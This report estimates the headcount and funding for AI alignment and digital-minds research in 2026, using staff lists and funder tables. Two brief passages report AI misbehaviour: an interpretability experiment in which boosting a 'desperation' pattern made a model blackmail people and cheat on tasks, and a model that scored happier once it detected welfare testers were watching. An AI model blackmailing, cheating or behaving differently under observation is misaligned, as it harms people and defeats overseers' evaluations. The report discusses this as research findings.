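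Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe the work of Google's AGI Safety and Alignment Team but don't give its size. The team's research includes monitoring the written reasoning of AI models, training better behaviour into Google's Gemini models, interpretability, and methods that let weak overseers supervise stronger systems. Work on severe risks used to be done largely within the team but has spread across "a huge number of teams" at Google. The time security staff spend helping to build monitoring for AI agents would count toward alignment, but nobody can say how many hours that is. The team has also advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years, much of it presumably by people Google doesn't employ.

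No newer headcount for Anthropic seems to be public. McAleese lists all 40 of its FTE under interpretability, but the company also employs alignment researchers who work on other things, so 40 is probably too low as well.

### From technical safety to alignment

Technical AI safety includes work that has little to do with alignment. When a reader asked whether the count was limited to misalignment, McAleese said it covers misuse too. Each organisation on the list has one category, so the FTE can be added up by subject. The following totals are a new calculation from the corrected list and exclude three closed organisations.

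| Subject | FTE | Largest organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed technical research | 190 | Google DeepMind, Apart Research, MATS |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic, Goodfire |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute, METR |
| Safety of language models | 82 | OpenAI, several university groups |
| Safety in reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 29 | David Krueger's group |
| AI security | 21 | Realm Labs, Palisade Research |
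| Forecasting and lock-in risk | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Other approaches, including AI control and theory | 53 | Redwood Research |
| **Total** | **604** | |

Removing evaluations, security, forecasting and lock-in from the technical list leaves 476 FTE. Also removing the 78 FTE at Apart Research, MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train, house or support other researchers, leaves 398. Alignment in the narrow sense therefore makes up between two thirds and four fifths of the list.

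This count is rough because each organisation is assigned to a single category, even if its work spans several. Some evaluators test whether a model deceives its developers, which is alignment research on any reasonable definition. Including the 19 FTE at Apollo Research, an evaluation group known for such tests, would raise the count from 476 to 495. But some of the "mixed" organisations spend part of their time on misuse. These errors partly offset one another, and each is smaller than the uncertainty about academics and companies.

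### Listed organisations that work on other problems

A few organisations on McAleese's lists work mainly on a transition problem other than alignment, so they belong in the count for those problems.

| Organisation | FTE | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI Objectives Institute | 16 | Tools for public deliberation |
| Forethought | 8 | The AGI transition as a whole |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 5 | S-risks, including conflict between AI systems |
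| Cosmos Institute | 5 | Human autonomy and reasoning in an age of AI |
| Formation Research | 2 | Lock-in of values or power |
| **Total** | **36** | |

Forethought and Formation Research are the clear cases. McAleese labels Formation Research "lock-in risk research" but labels the other three just "research", so their place in the table is based on what they are generally known for. The Center on Long-Term Risk is the most doubtful of them because research on preventing conflict between AI systems overlaps with alignment.

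All five make up 3.3% of the roughly 1,100 FTE in AI safety, and the two clear cases make up 0.9%. Only Formation Research is on the technical list, so removing all five barely changes the baseline for alignment but lowers the non-technical total by nearly 7%. A generous count would also include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study the wider social effects of AI and the power of technology companies and have 15 FTE each. That would bring the total to 66 FTE, or 6%.

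The 36 people are only about 3% of the 1,100 in AI safety, but they would be a large addition to fields that 80,000 Hours estimates have tens of people each. Anyone who counts them under the other transition problems has to subtract them from the AI safety total. Nearly half of the 36 come from McAleese's guess about the AI Objectives Institute, so anyone using the figure should check that guess first.

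The reclassification misses people who work on other problems inside organisations devoted to alignment or general AI policy. A governance institute with 40 staff may have three who study coups, but McAleese's list would count all 40 as working on AI safety. The true share of people working on other problems is probably above 3%.

### A range for late 2026

Three figures for the size of the field are in circulation: 600, about 1,000 and "a few thousand". They measure different things.

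McAleese's figure of 600 covers technical safety staff at known organisations in September 2025. It includes evaluators and security specialists who don't work on alignment, and leaves out many academics and company employees who do. The figure of 1,000 also includes the advocates and policy staff McAleese counted. 80,000 Hours has also estimated that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. That estimate is an upper bound for alignment, because it includes people working on misuse and on concentration of power. 80,000 Hours cites the small numbers as part of its case for more work, and its *Loss of control* still describes the risk from power-seeking AI as neglected.

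One estimate for technical alignment alone starts from the 398–476 FTE on McAleese's list. At 21% annual growth, that range rises by about a quarter over fourteen months, to 500–600 FTE in late 2026. This is a lower bound because it assumes that McAleese missed nobody.

The evidence from the companies suggests otherwise. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have 85 FTE between them on the list. If the real number is two or three times that, the total rises by 85 to 170. Academics and Chinese institutes could easily add as many again. The reader who thought the count was 50–100% too low was guessing from past revisions, but these additions also make that range plausible. Applying it gives a total of 750 to 1,200.

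| Assumption | Technical alignment in late 2026, FTE |
|---|---|
| Alignment organisations on the list, nobody missing | 500–600 |
| The same, plus 50–100% for missing people | 750–1,200 |
| All technical safety on the list, plus 100% | 1,500 |

A reasonable range is 500 to 1,500 FTE, and the best single estimate is about 1,000. 80,000 Hours' number therefore seems about right for late 2026, but largely by luck, because the non-technical staff it wrongly includes roughly offset the alignment researchers missing from the list.

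None of this includes trainees. AI safety research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, and if the average fellow worked full time for three months, they would add another 500–600 FTE. Hilton's rule of excluding people who are still learning seems right for a baseline, provided that counts of the smaller fields exclude their fellows too. A headcount also leaves out any research that AI systems now do themselves.

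For AI safety as a whole, the same method starts from 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTE. Growth to late 2026 brings the total to about 1,400, and the same allowance for missing people raises it to roughly 2,100 to 2,900, so "a few thousand" is believable for the wider field. Smaller fields should be compared with this figure if their counts include non-researchers, and with the 1,000 if they count only researchers.

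## Counting the money for AI safety and the share that goes to alignment

Philanthropic funders expect to give about $1.85 billion for AI safety in 2026, more than three times what they gave in 2025. Nobody publishes the share that goes to technical alignment. Estimating it means sorting the grants by purpose, then adding what AI companies, governments and universities spend on their own research.

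### The main funders

The $1.85 billion is the sum of the forecasts in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a crowdfunding platform for AI safety projects, and its bulletin of 1 November covers thirteen funders. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the totals were calculated for this report.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
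| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Published by the funder |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess from a partial announcement |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Published upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | Plan in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
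| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Published forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Guess |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Projection from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 | Guess from a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Projection from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left in its predecessor |
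| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It provided 72% of the 2025 total, so an error in the estimate of its giving would distort the total more than the same percentage error in the estimates for all the other funders combined.

The forecasts for 2026 have changed a lot within a few months. In the summer the bulletin forecast $350 million from Longview, which advises wealthy donors. It got this figure by doubling the six-month increase in the running total on Longview's website, from $89 million to $266 million. It now uses Longview's old target of $200 million, which Longview would nearly have reached by June if the whole increase was for AI safety. The forecast for SFF has risen from $30 million to $64 million, and Astralis, which wasn't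 on the summer list, adds $100 million. The total has stayed near $1.8 billion because these changes nearly cancel out, which isn't evidence that the total is right.

The 2025 column is somewhat too low because it omits Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025.

This funding is all recent. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* quotes an estimate that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. The effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on it in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimated spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. These estimates define the field differently, so we can't calculate an exact growth rate from them, but grants in 2025 were about 14 times the 2019 figure.

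New donors account for little of the growth. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), when first posted on the online forum LessWrong, noted that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had all been in the field for a long time. That may change if AI companies' shares make more people rich. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a further $40 billion a year that depends on two stock-market listings. AI safety is only one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports, but even a tenth of the $40 billion would be twice the 2026 total.

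### Overlaps and wider budgets

The table counts some dollars twice. In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to AI safety and now also makes grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had sent $2.8 million through Manifund by November. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons, where several donors share a panel of evaluators. Even if every dollar BlueDot gives away came from Coefficient Giving, these overlaps would total about $16 million, less than 1% of the 2026 figure. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of SFF's main round this year. If Coefficient Giving's total includes that money, the overlap rises to 2.4%.

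Adding the amounts recipients report to the amounts funders report would be a much bigger mistake. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and three of them (Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF) already have rows in the table. Another supporter is the AI Safety Fund, which raised over $10 million from AI companies and from donors including Schmidt Sciences, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The same dollar could therefore appear in the accounts of Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and FAR.AI.

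Grants awarded in a year also differ from money spent that year. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is receiving $68 million from Coefficient Giving over three years. All of it counts as 2026 giving, but Epoch will spend most of it in later years. When a field's funding is rising quickly, as it is here, grant totals are much higher than what researchers are spending.

Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for everything the Swiss foundation supports, including animal welfare and democracy. Some of the money in other rows goes to transition problems other than alignment. Longview has had a private fund for digital minds, for example, and the GTR fund's list of interests includes power concentration. This money and Forethought's staff should be counted toward those other problems.

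### Checking the three largest forecasts

Coefficient Giving has confirmed its own forecast. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These figures exclude biosecurity, to which it has committed more than $150 million so far this year. The description of the AI figures doesn't mention policy, so the total for all AI work may be higher.

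Manifund calculated its $409 million for 2025 by adding two funds in Coefficient Giving's public grants database, $324 million for AI and $85 million for catastrophic risks in general. This overcounts because the second fund also supports work unrelated to AI. It also undercounts because the database omits some AI grants. The AI fund's total is lower than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for only part of its AI work. A fair range for 2025 seems to be $350–410 million.

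Spending by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is much harder to check. Zaremba said in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. By November the foundation had not published a list of these grants, so the $250 million in the table is a guess. It also covers the whole programme, and alignment is only part of one of the four areas. An even split would give model safety about $60 million. Alignment would receive less than that, because OpenAI says the area includes independent testing and industry standards as well as basic research.

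The foundation's better-known pledge of at least $1 billion is broader still. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), the pledge covers curing diseases, jobs and other programmes as well as AI resilience. In December 2025 the foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, for purposes that Fortune (2026) describes as AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity. Manifund reasonably counts none of this as AI safety.

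Longview Philanthropy (2025) reported directing over $50 million that year. A member of its team later said over $60 million, and a 2026 job posting listed over $75 million. The highest figure covers all of Longview's causes, including work on nuclear weapons. Its website currently gives no target for 2026.

### Sorting grants by purpose

The funders' own labels don't separate alignment from the rest of AI safety. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants list puts a fellowship in European technology policy under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", the same heading it uses for AI research. Longterm Wiki's *ERA*, a copy of a grant record, shows $2.3 million for research fellowships on AI risk under a heading for building the whole field of catastrophic risk. To measure alignment's share, someone has to read each grant's purpose and assign it a category, such as alignment, evaluations, security, governance,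 training or another transition problem.

SFF's 2025 grants are a useful example because a hand-coded breakdown of them by cause already exists. It assigns each of 89 recipients to one or two causes after a look at its website. The assignments are based on the past two years of work, because many groups have recently moved into AI. The minimum for a cause counts only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly on it. The maximum adds the full grant of every other organisation that does some work on it, and the best guess is the average of the two.

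| Cause, SFF grants in 2025 | Minimum | Maximum | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2 million | $30.6 million | $29.4 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.6 million |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.03 million | $0.3 million | $0.2 million |
| Various | $1.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.1 million |

AI received about 86% of the money, and the narrow range suggests that mixed organisations don't affect this share much. But the AI category includes governance and advocacy, and the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, SFF's founding donor, include liability laws, speed limits on AI and certification of data centres. The alignment share is therefore probably well below 86%. Coding the AI grants again by type of work would give a figure for alignment alone.

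The same method works for Coefficient Giving. Eight of its grants have public amounts and clear purposes, including one listed in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. The codes in this table are new.

| Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, a new group led by Geoffrey Irving | $160 million | Alignment |
| Redwood Research | $70 million over two years | Alignment, including AI control |
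| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Data and forecasting |
| BlueDot Impact | $25.6 million over three years | Training |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million over two years | Governance |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians | $10 million | Alignment, probably |
| ERA | $2.3 million | Training |
| Training for Good | $0.5 million | Governance |
| **Total** | **$348 million** | |

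Resolution and Redwood alone make up 66% of the money. If we generously assume that all trainees at both training organisations go into alignment, adding those organisations and Tsimerman's institute raises the share to 77%. Averaging the two figures, following the SFF rule, gives about 70%.

That is almost certainly too high for Coefficient Giving as a whole. Four of the eight grants come from its September announcement, which presents the grants the organization is proudest of, and alignment accounts for 78% of the money in those four. None of the other four is mainly for alignment. Because the result depends so much on where the grants come from, this sample can show how coding works but can't settle the share.

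An earlier analysis of the full database suggests a much lower share. According to Longterm Wiki, it found $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks. The $28 million is 17% of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed that year. Without evaluations and benchmarks, about $9 million remains, or 5% of the commitments. These shares are probably too low, because the database is incomplete and some evaluations count as alignment research.

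The database is now missing so many grants that coding it would be misleading. By mid-October it showed $287 million in grants for 2026 across the two funds, less than Coefficient Giving committed in August alone. The missing grants include a total of $240 million to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute. Coding only the public list would miss nearly all the alignment money that Coefficient Giving has described by name.

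Manifund's database of grants, Trace, fills some of these gaps. Trace covered $2.8 billion in AI safety funding at its launch in August, according to *Announcing Trace*, and $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants by November. Users can download it and break down the funding by cause. But Manifund warns that AI assigns most of the cause tags and may get them wrong, and that totals for funders that don't report their giving are guesses. Trace's estimate of what the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund will give in 2026 is $25 million, while the figure in Manifund's own bulletin is $40 million. Someone classifying the grants could start from Trace, check the largest ones by hand and check a random sample of the rest. Because the money is so concentrated, the largest few dozen grants might cover most of it.

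Two other measures can serve as a rough check on the share. In the staff list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, 36–43% of all the people in AI safety are at organisations that work on alignment. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) classes about 60% of recent events in the field's history as technical safety, which is broader than alignment. Neither measures money, and alignment research may cost more per person than policy work because it needs computing power. Still, both make 5% look far too low and 78% rather high.

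### Companies, governments and universities

Grant totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which the companies don't publish. Zaremba says only that they are investing "substantial resources". In a funding overview, McAleese estimated the amount by multiplying the size of each team by its median salary, then doubling the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. The doubling was based on the accounts of two non-profits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times what they spent on wages. The estimated total for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture was $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million.

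That estimate is now out of date, mainly because the teams have grown. The overview assumed 5–20 safety staff at DeepMind, 5–20 at OpenAI and 10–40 at Anthropic. McAleese's later headcounts are 30, 15 and 40. With the same costs per person, $400,000 at DeepMind and $600,000 at the other two, the total is $45 million.

It could easily be much higher. If the three companies have two to three times as many alignment researchers as McAleese counted, they have 170–255. Some employers offer pay packages of $1 million, and doubling that to cover other costs gives $2 million a person. At $1–2 million each, the companies would be spending $170–510 million. Even that may be too low, because training and testing large models can take far more computing power than a non-profit could afford.

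Companies also support outside researchers. Nvidia has committed computing power to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia itself values this contribution at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, and nobody has said how much of it will go to alignment.

The clearest government figure is for the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It started in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million (about $35 million), with grants to a first group of 60 recipients. UK AISI says that £5.6 million of this comes from OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also contribute, so part of the fund is already in the table of funders. The British government also announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute, but the institute mainly does evaluations,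 so it would be wrong to count its whole budget as alignment spending.

The estimates differ most for universities. McAleese's funding overview gives a range of $220,000 to $64 million a year for academic work on AI safety that the usual philanthropists don't pay for. Its best guess was $1 million in a normal year and $11 million in 2023, when the US National Science Foundation began a two-year, $20 million programme, a quarter of it funded by Open Philanthropy. The range is so wide because computer science departments do much adjacent work, such as research on making AI systems robust or transparent.

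### A range for alignment

The low estimate assumes that 20% of grant money goes to alignment. This is close to the 17% found by coding Coefficient Giving's 2024 grants, and to the 24% of its 2026 commitments that the three alignment grants described above would account for. Twenty percent of the 2026 total is $370 million. Those three grants already provide $240 million, so all the other grants would have to provide only $130 million to reach the low estimate.

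The high estimate assumes that 60% of the money goes to alignment. This figure comes from using the 70% share found in the sample of eight grants for most funders, but only 25% for the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic and Astralis, whose interests lie mostly outside alignment. The result is 59% of the total, or about $1.1 billion, which rounds to 60%.

For companies, the low estimate is $45 million and the high estimate is $510 million. For governments and universities, the low estimate is roughly $20 million, which includes the Alignment Project's funding spread over two years and McAleese's $1 million for academics. The high estimate is about $100 million, which includes all of the Alignment Project's funding in one year and McAleese's upper limit of $64 million.

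| Money for technical alignment in 2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $370 million | $1,110 million |
| Companies' own teams | $45 million | $510 million |
| Governments and universities | $20 million | $100 million |
| **Total** | **$435 million** | **$1,720 million** |

All the figures in this table are estimates, even those that start from published totals. The share of grants that goes to alignment affects them far more than any doubtful row in the table of funders. For example, replacing the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation with the $130 million it has described would reduce the low estimate by only $24 million. The same method gives about $180–950 million for 2025.

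These figures are commitments, and spending in 2026 is probably lower. If a typical grant lasts two years, researchers are now spending half of what funders awarded in 2025 and half of what they awarded in 2026. Spending on alignment would then be about $300 million to $1.3 billion. This range is better for comparison with another field's annual budget, while the $435 million to $1.7 billion in commitments is better for comparison with grants awarded in 2026.

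The headcount gives a separate estimate of spending. About 1,000 people work on technical alignment, and at McAleese's cost of $300,000 to $600,000 per person, the total would be $300–600 million. Higher pay and more computing would raise that total, but it suggests that actual spending in 2026 is in the lower half of the estimated range.

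## Counting people and money for digital minds

About 50 full-time-equivalent people work on digital minds, at a cost of something like $10 million a year. Both figures are rough. The published estimates don't list the people or grants they count, so the best available check is to add up the staff and spending of the known organisations.

### The published estimates

In early 2024, 80,000 Hours knew of "maybe only a few dozen people" focused on the most useful questions, and of little dedicated funding, according to its article *Is understanding the moral status of digital minds a pressing world problem?* (Fenwick, 2024). In *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, Birnbaum (2026) put the field at probably fewer than 50 full-time workers, with funding in the low millions of dollars. Neither writer explains how they arrived at the numbers, and Birnbaum lists the field's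 size and growth among the questions that still need an answer.

The "handful" of people in 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide is fewer than its figure for 2024, although the field grew in between. The guide may cover a narrower group, such as people who study how to treat digital minds rather than whether AI can be conscious.

Birnbaum's estimate draws partly on conversations at ConCon, a conference on AI consciousness and welfare that the non-profit Eleos AI held in Berkeley in November 2025. About 150 people came, at least three times as many as Birnbaum thinks work on the subject full time. The two numbers are compatible because conferences also attract students, part-timers and people who are just curious. Birnbaum, for example, went to find out how others weighed the subject against other causes. If 100 of the 150 spent a tenth of their working time on digital minds, they would add only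 the equivalent of 10 full-time people.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), an early 2025 survey of 67 experts, gives a rough minimum for the number of digital minds researchers. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital minds research groups, but so few people specialised in the subject that they also invited AI researchers, forecasters and philosophers. Only 18 of the 67 were categorised as digital minds researchers.

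### Adding up the organisations

Few of the organisations publish their staffing in FTE, so this count starts with the people named in public sources. Eleos is the clearest case. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (June 2026) names four of its senior staff, and press coverage names a fifth. Eleos was also recruiting a head of operations and research scientists.

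Rethink Priorities, a research group that also works on animal welfare, has an AI Cognition Initiative with at least two researchers. Jeff Sebo directs New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, which covers animals as well as AI. Lucius Caviola directs Cambridge Digital Minds, which is hiring and runs a fellowship, a workshop and an online course. The University of Toronto's Artificial Consciousness Initiative started in autumn 2026 as a three-year pilot, with four academics and a postdoctoral fellowship.

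Among the AI companies, Anthropic employs Kyle Fish as an AI welfare researcher. It has also hired Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about the moral status of AI, though welfare isn't necessarily Carlsmith's main job. Google DeepMind hired the philosopher Henry Shevlin, starting in May 2026, to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for AGI, according to *AI Is Getting Philosophical* in the technology newsletter Braun and Brains. Shevlin also still works part time at Cambridge, so the job adds well under one FTE to work on digital minds.

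The FTE ranges below are new estimates. They allow for colleagues whom the sources don't name and for people who also do other work.

| Group | People named | FTE in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eleos AI | 5 | 5–9 |
| Rethink Priorities | 2 | 2–5 |
| NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy | 1 | 1–4 |
| Cambridge Digital Minds | 1 | 2–6 |
| University of Toronto | 4 | 1–3 |
| AI companies | 2 | 2–8 |
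| Other non-profits and funders | 3 | 4–12 |
| Other academics, research fellows and independents | not counted | 8–25 |
| **Total** | **18** | **25–72** |

The last row of the table is the least reliable. *Digital Minds in 2025* (Caviola, Saad and Millership, 2026) lists eight books on digital minds that eleven authors published, drafted or announced in 2025. Most of those authors don't work at the organisations in the table, and a professor who writes a book on AI consciousness also teaches and publishes on other subjects. Longview Philanthropy funds one- or two-year research fellowships, but hasn't said how many it has awarded.

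The table excludes trainees, as does the count for alignment. Including them would make the field look much bigger. Research training grew considerably early in the year, according to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* (2026). MATS, the Future Impact Group and several other fellowships now take people who want to work on digital minds, and Neuromatch's *AI Sentience Scholars* supports early-career researchers.

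The middle of the range is just under 50. Since January the field has gained the Toronto team, Shevlin, probably some new staff at Eleos and Cambridge, and perhaps the first people from Longview's latest funding round. Together they might add 5–15 FTE. If so, the middle of the range would have been around 40 in January, so Birnbaum's "fewer than 50" was probably right then but is now about as likely to be wrong as right. The field also loses people, as it did when Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had done research on digital minds, closed in 2025.

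PRISM, a non-profit that brings together people who study machine sentience, has published a map of the field's organisations. Asking each of them for its FTE would take a few days, and the answers would replace most of the guesses in the table.

### The money

Substantial dedicated funding for work on digital minds began in 2025. That year Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund invited applications through Longview's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work*. Caviola and colleagues call this the first large funding call for this kind of work. The consortium didn't announce a total, but it left good projects unfunded. Longview's *Digital Sentience Fund* asked donors for about $2.5 million to pay for projects that it had vetted and that were ready to start.

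A second round closed in July 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered project grants (typically $50,000 to $2 million), research fellowships worth $55,000 to $150,000 a year, and stipends for people changing careers. The total is hard to estimate from these terms, because ten project grants could add up to $500,000 or $20 million, and Longview has not published the awards. Longview also funds the Toronto initiative but has not disclosed the amount.

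Even less information is available on the other funders. Macroscopic has made AI welfare one of its focus areas and expects to expand its grants considerably. Granted AI, a grant-listing site, includes Eleos, Rethink Priorities and two NYU centres among Macroscopic's past recipients, but gives no amounts for digital minds. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, now seems willing to fund work on digital minds that Coefficient Giving recommends. The smallest item is Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, for research on how AI systems treat one another, which has a first prize of $20,000.

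The grants don't add up to a total, so the headcount has to serve as a check on spending. Judging by Longview's fellowships, a researcher outside the companies probably costs $100,000 to $250,000 a year with overheads. Company staff cost more; McAleese's figure for Anthropic was $600,000. At the low end of the outside range, 25 FTE with two in companies would cost $3.5 million a year. At the high end, 72 FTE with eight in companies would cost about $21 million. A field of 50 with average costs would need around $10 million.

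Birnbaum's two figures are only loosely consistent. If 50 people shared $3 million, each would have $60,000, which is close to the lowest salary Longview offers. "Low millions" probably refers to grants, with universities and AI companies paying many of the salaries. The figure might still be right for grants, though a single award at the top of Longview's usual range would make up much of it. It is probably too low as an estimate of all spending on digital minds in 2026.

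### Neighbouring fields

Consciousness science, philosophy of mind and animal ethics all bear on digital minds, and each is far larger than the focused field. Fenwick cites a 2020 survey in which more than 1,000 professional philosophers gave their views on AI consciousness, though answering the survey doesn't mean they work on the question. Nearly 40% were inclined to think that some future AI systems would be conscious, and about 27% that they wouldn't.

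The focused field has directly used some adjacent work. In 2023, 19 experts used each of the leading scientific theories of consciousness to list properties to look for in an AI system. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a mind is conscious when its specialised parts, such as perception and memory, share information through a common "workspace", so researchers can check whether an AI system has anything like one. Neuroscientists developed that theory to explain animals and people, so it would be wrong to give their field a weight of zero. If 500 consciousness scientists (an invented number) each counted as a twentieth of a focused worker, they would add 25 FTE, half as much again as the focused field.

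This choice affects the funding total even more. Longview Philanthropy's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience* names the Astera Institute as the new home of The Navigation Fund's work on digital minds. Astera plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. That is about $60 million a year, six times the estimate for the whole focused field. Counting it in full would make digital minds look well funded, even if none of the neuroscientists worked on how to treat AI systems.

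Other groups in neighbouring fields may create the problem rather than solve it. Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, has connected a simulation of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body and wants to do the same with a mouse. One critic replied that the body simulation, not the wiring of the brain, drives the fly's behaviour. Eon's chief executive says the company keeps each run as short as possible, partly out of caution about what the fly might experience. But its engineers are trying to build something that might be a digital mind, so they don't belong in a count of people who study how to treat one.

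Interpretability research is harder to categorise because it can serve both welfare and alignment. In 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team identified 171 patterns inside one of its models that correspond to emotions and affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model blackmailed people and cheated on its tasks more often; strengthening the pattern for calm made it do both less often. This work could help safety teams prevent misbehaviour and welfare researchers look for distress. McAleese's list has 122 FTE in interpretability, so if just 5% of their time helped with welfare, the count for digital minds would rise by about six FTE. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has also published a measure of "functional wellbeing", on which creative work and kindness raise a model's score and attempts to break its safeguards lower it.

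### Whether the numbers of digital minds make the case

People who want more work on digital minds usually begin with how many there could be. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2025) suggests that hundreds of millions could exist by 2050. The median expert in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 50% chance that someone will have created a digital mind by then. Asked to suppose that the first one arrives by 2040 and is based on machine learning, the experts expected that within five years of its arrival, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

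Sebo's *Principles for AI welfare research* argues that such numbers matter even if each system has only a small chance of feeling anything. If there are 300 million systems, each with a 1% chance of being conscious and, if conscious, a tenth of a human's capacity for welfare, multiplying the three numbers gives the equivalent of 300,000 people. The 1% and the tenth are invented, and Shiller's estimate of the number of systems is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so the answer could as easily be 3,000 or 30 million. The calculation also leaves out whether those lives would be good or bad. The surveyed experts disagreed about that but leaned slightly towards good.

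The survey probably overstates the case too, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge, because people who find digital minds plausible are more likely to study them and to answer surveys about them. Birnbaum, who is sympathetic, thinks the argument that the future will hold vast numbers of digital minds is underdeveloped, and left ConCon more doubtful that anyone can do much about them yet.

Fifty people is a small number for a problem that might affect billions of minds, but the number could be low because nobody knows what an additional person should do. The hardest obstacle is finding out what an AI system feels, if anything. In the discussion below Birnbaum's post, David Reinstein asked why anyone should expect the part of a system that produces answers to have access to the part that feels. By analogy, if a programmer called Sam built a device that answers questions, asking the device whether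 Sam is happy wouldn't show whether he is. Others replied that animals can't report anything, and that researchers could train models to describe themselves accurately on matters where the answer is known.

So far the evidence mostly favours Reinstein. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that a recent Anthropic model registered as markedly happier once it detected that the welfare team was asking, which suggests that models are learning to do well in welfare tests. The training Birnbaum describes might fix this. Checking a model's answers against its internal states, which the same model requested of its developers, might also help.

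### Demands for a cost-effectiveness case

In 2024, members of the effective altruism movement debated whether at least 5% of its people and unrestricted money should go to AI welfare. By the previous year's estimate of the movement's funding, 5% was about $49 million a year. Critics objected that the money would have to come from causes with measurable results, and that nobody had estimated what spending it on AI welfare would achieve. Birnbaum cites a 2019 Rethink Priorities study that found each dollar spent on campaigns to change companies' treatment of chickens affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life, but no comparable figure exists for digital minds.

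Supporters reply that early research rarely has one. Alignment didn't when its funding was this small, and factory farming would have been far easier to stop before the industry grew. This is a reasonable defence of a small field, since research is how anyone would learn whether the larger sum is worth spending. It doesn't justify $49 million a year, and some supporters agreed that a field with so few trained people could not have spent that much well.

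Other supporters ask for less, about 5% of what alignment gets. About 1,000 people work on alignment, so 5% would be about 50 people. Digital minds may already have that many, but its funding is almost certainly below 5% of alignment's.

### Waiting for aligned AI

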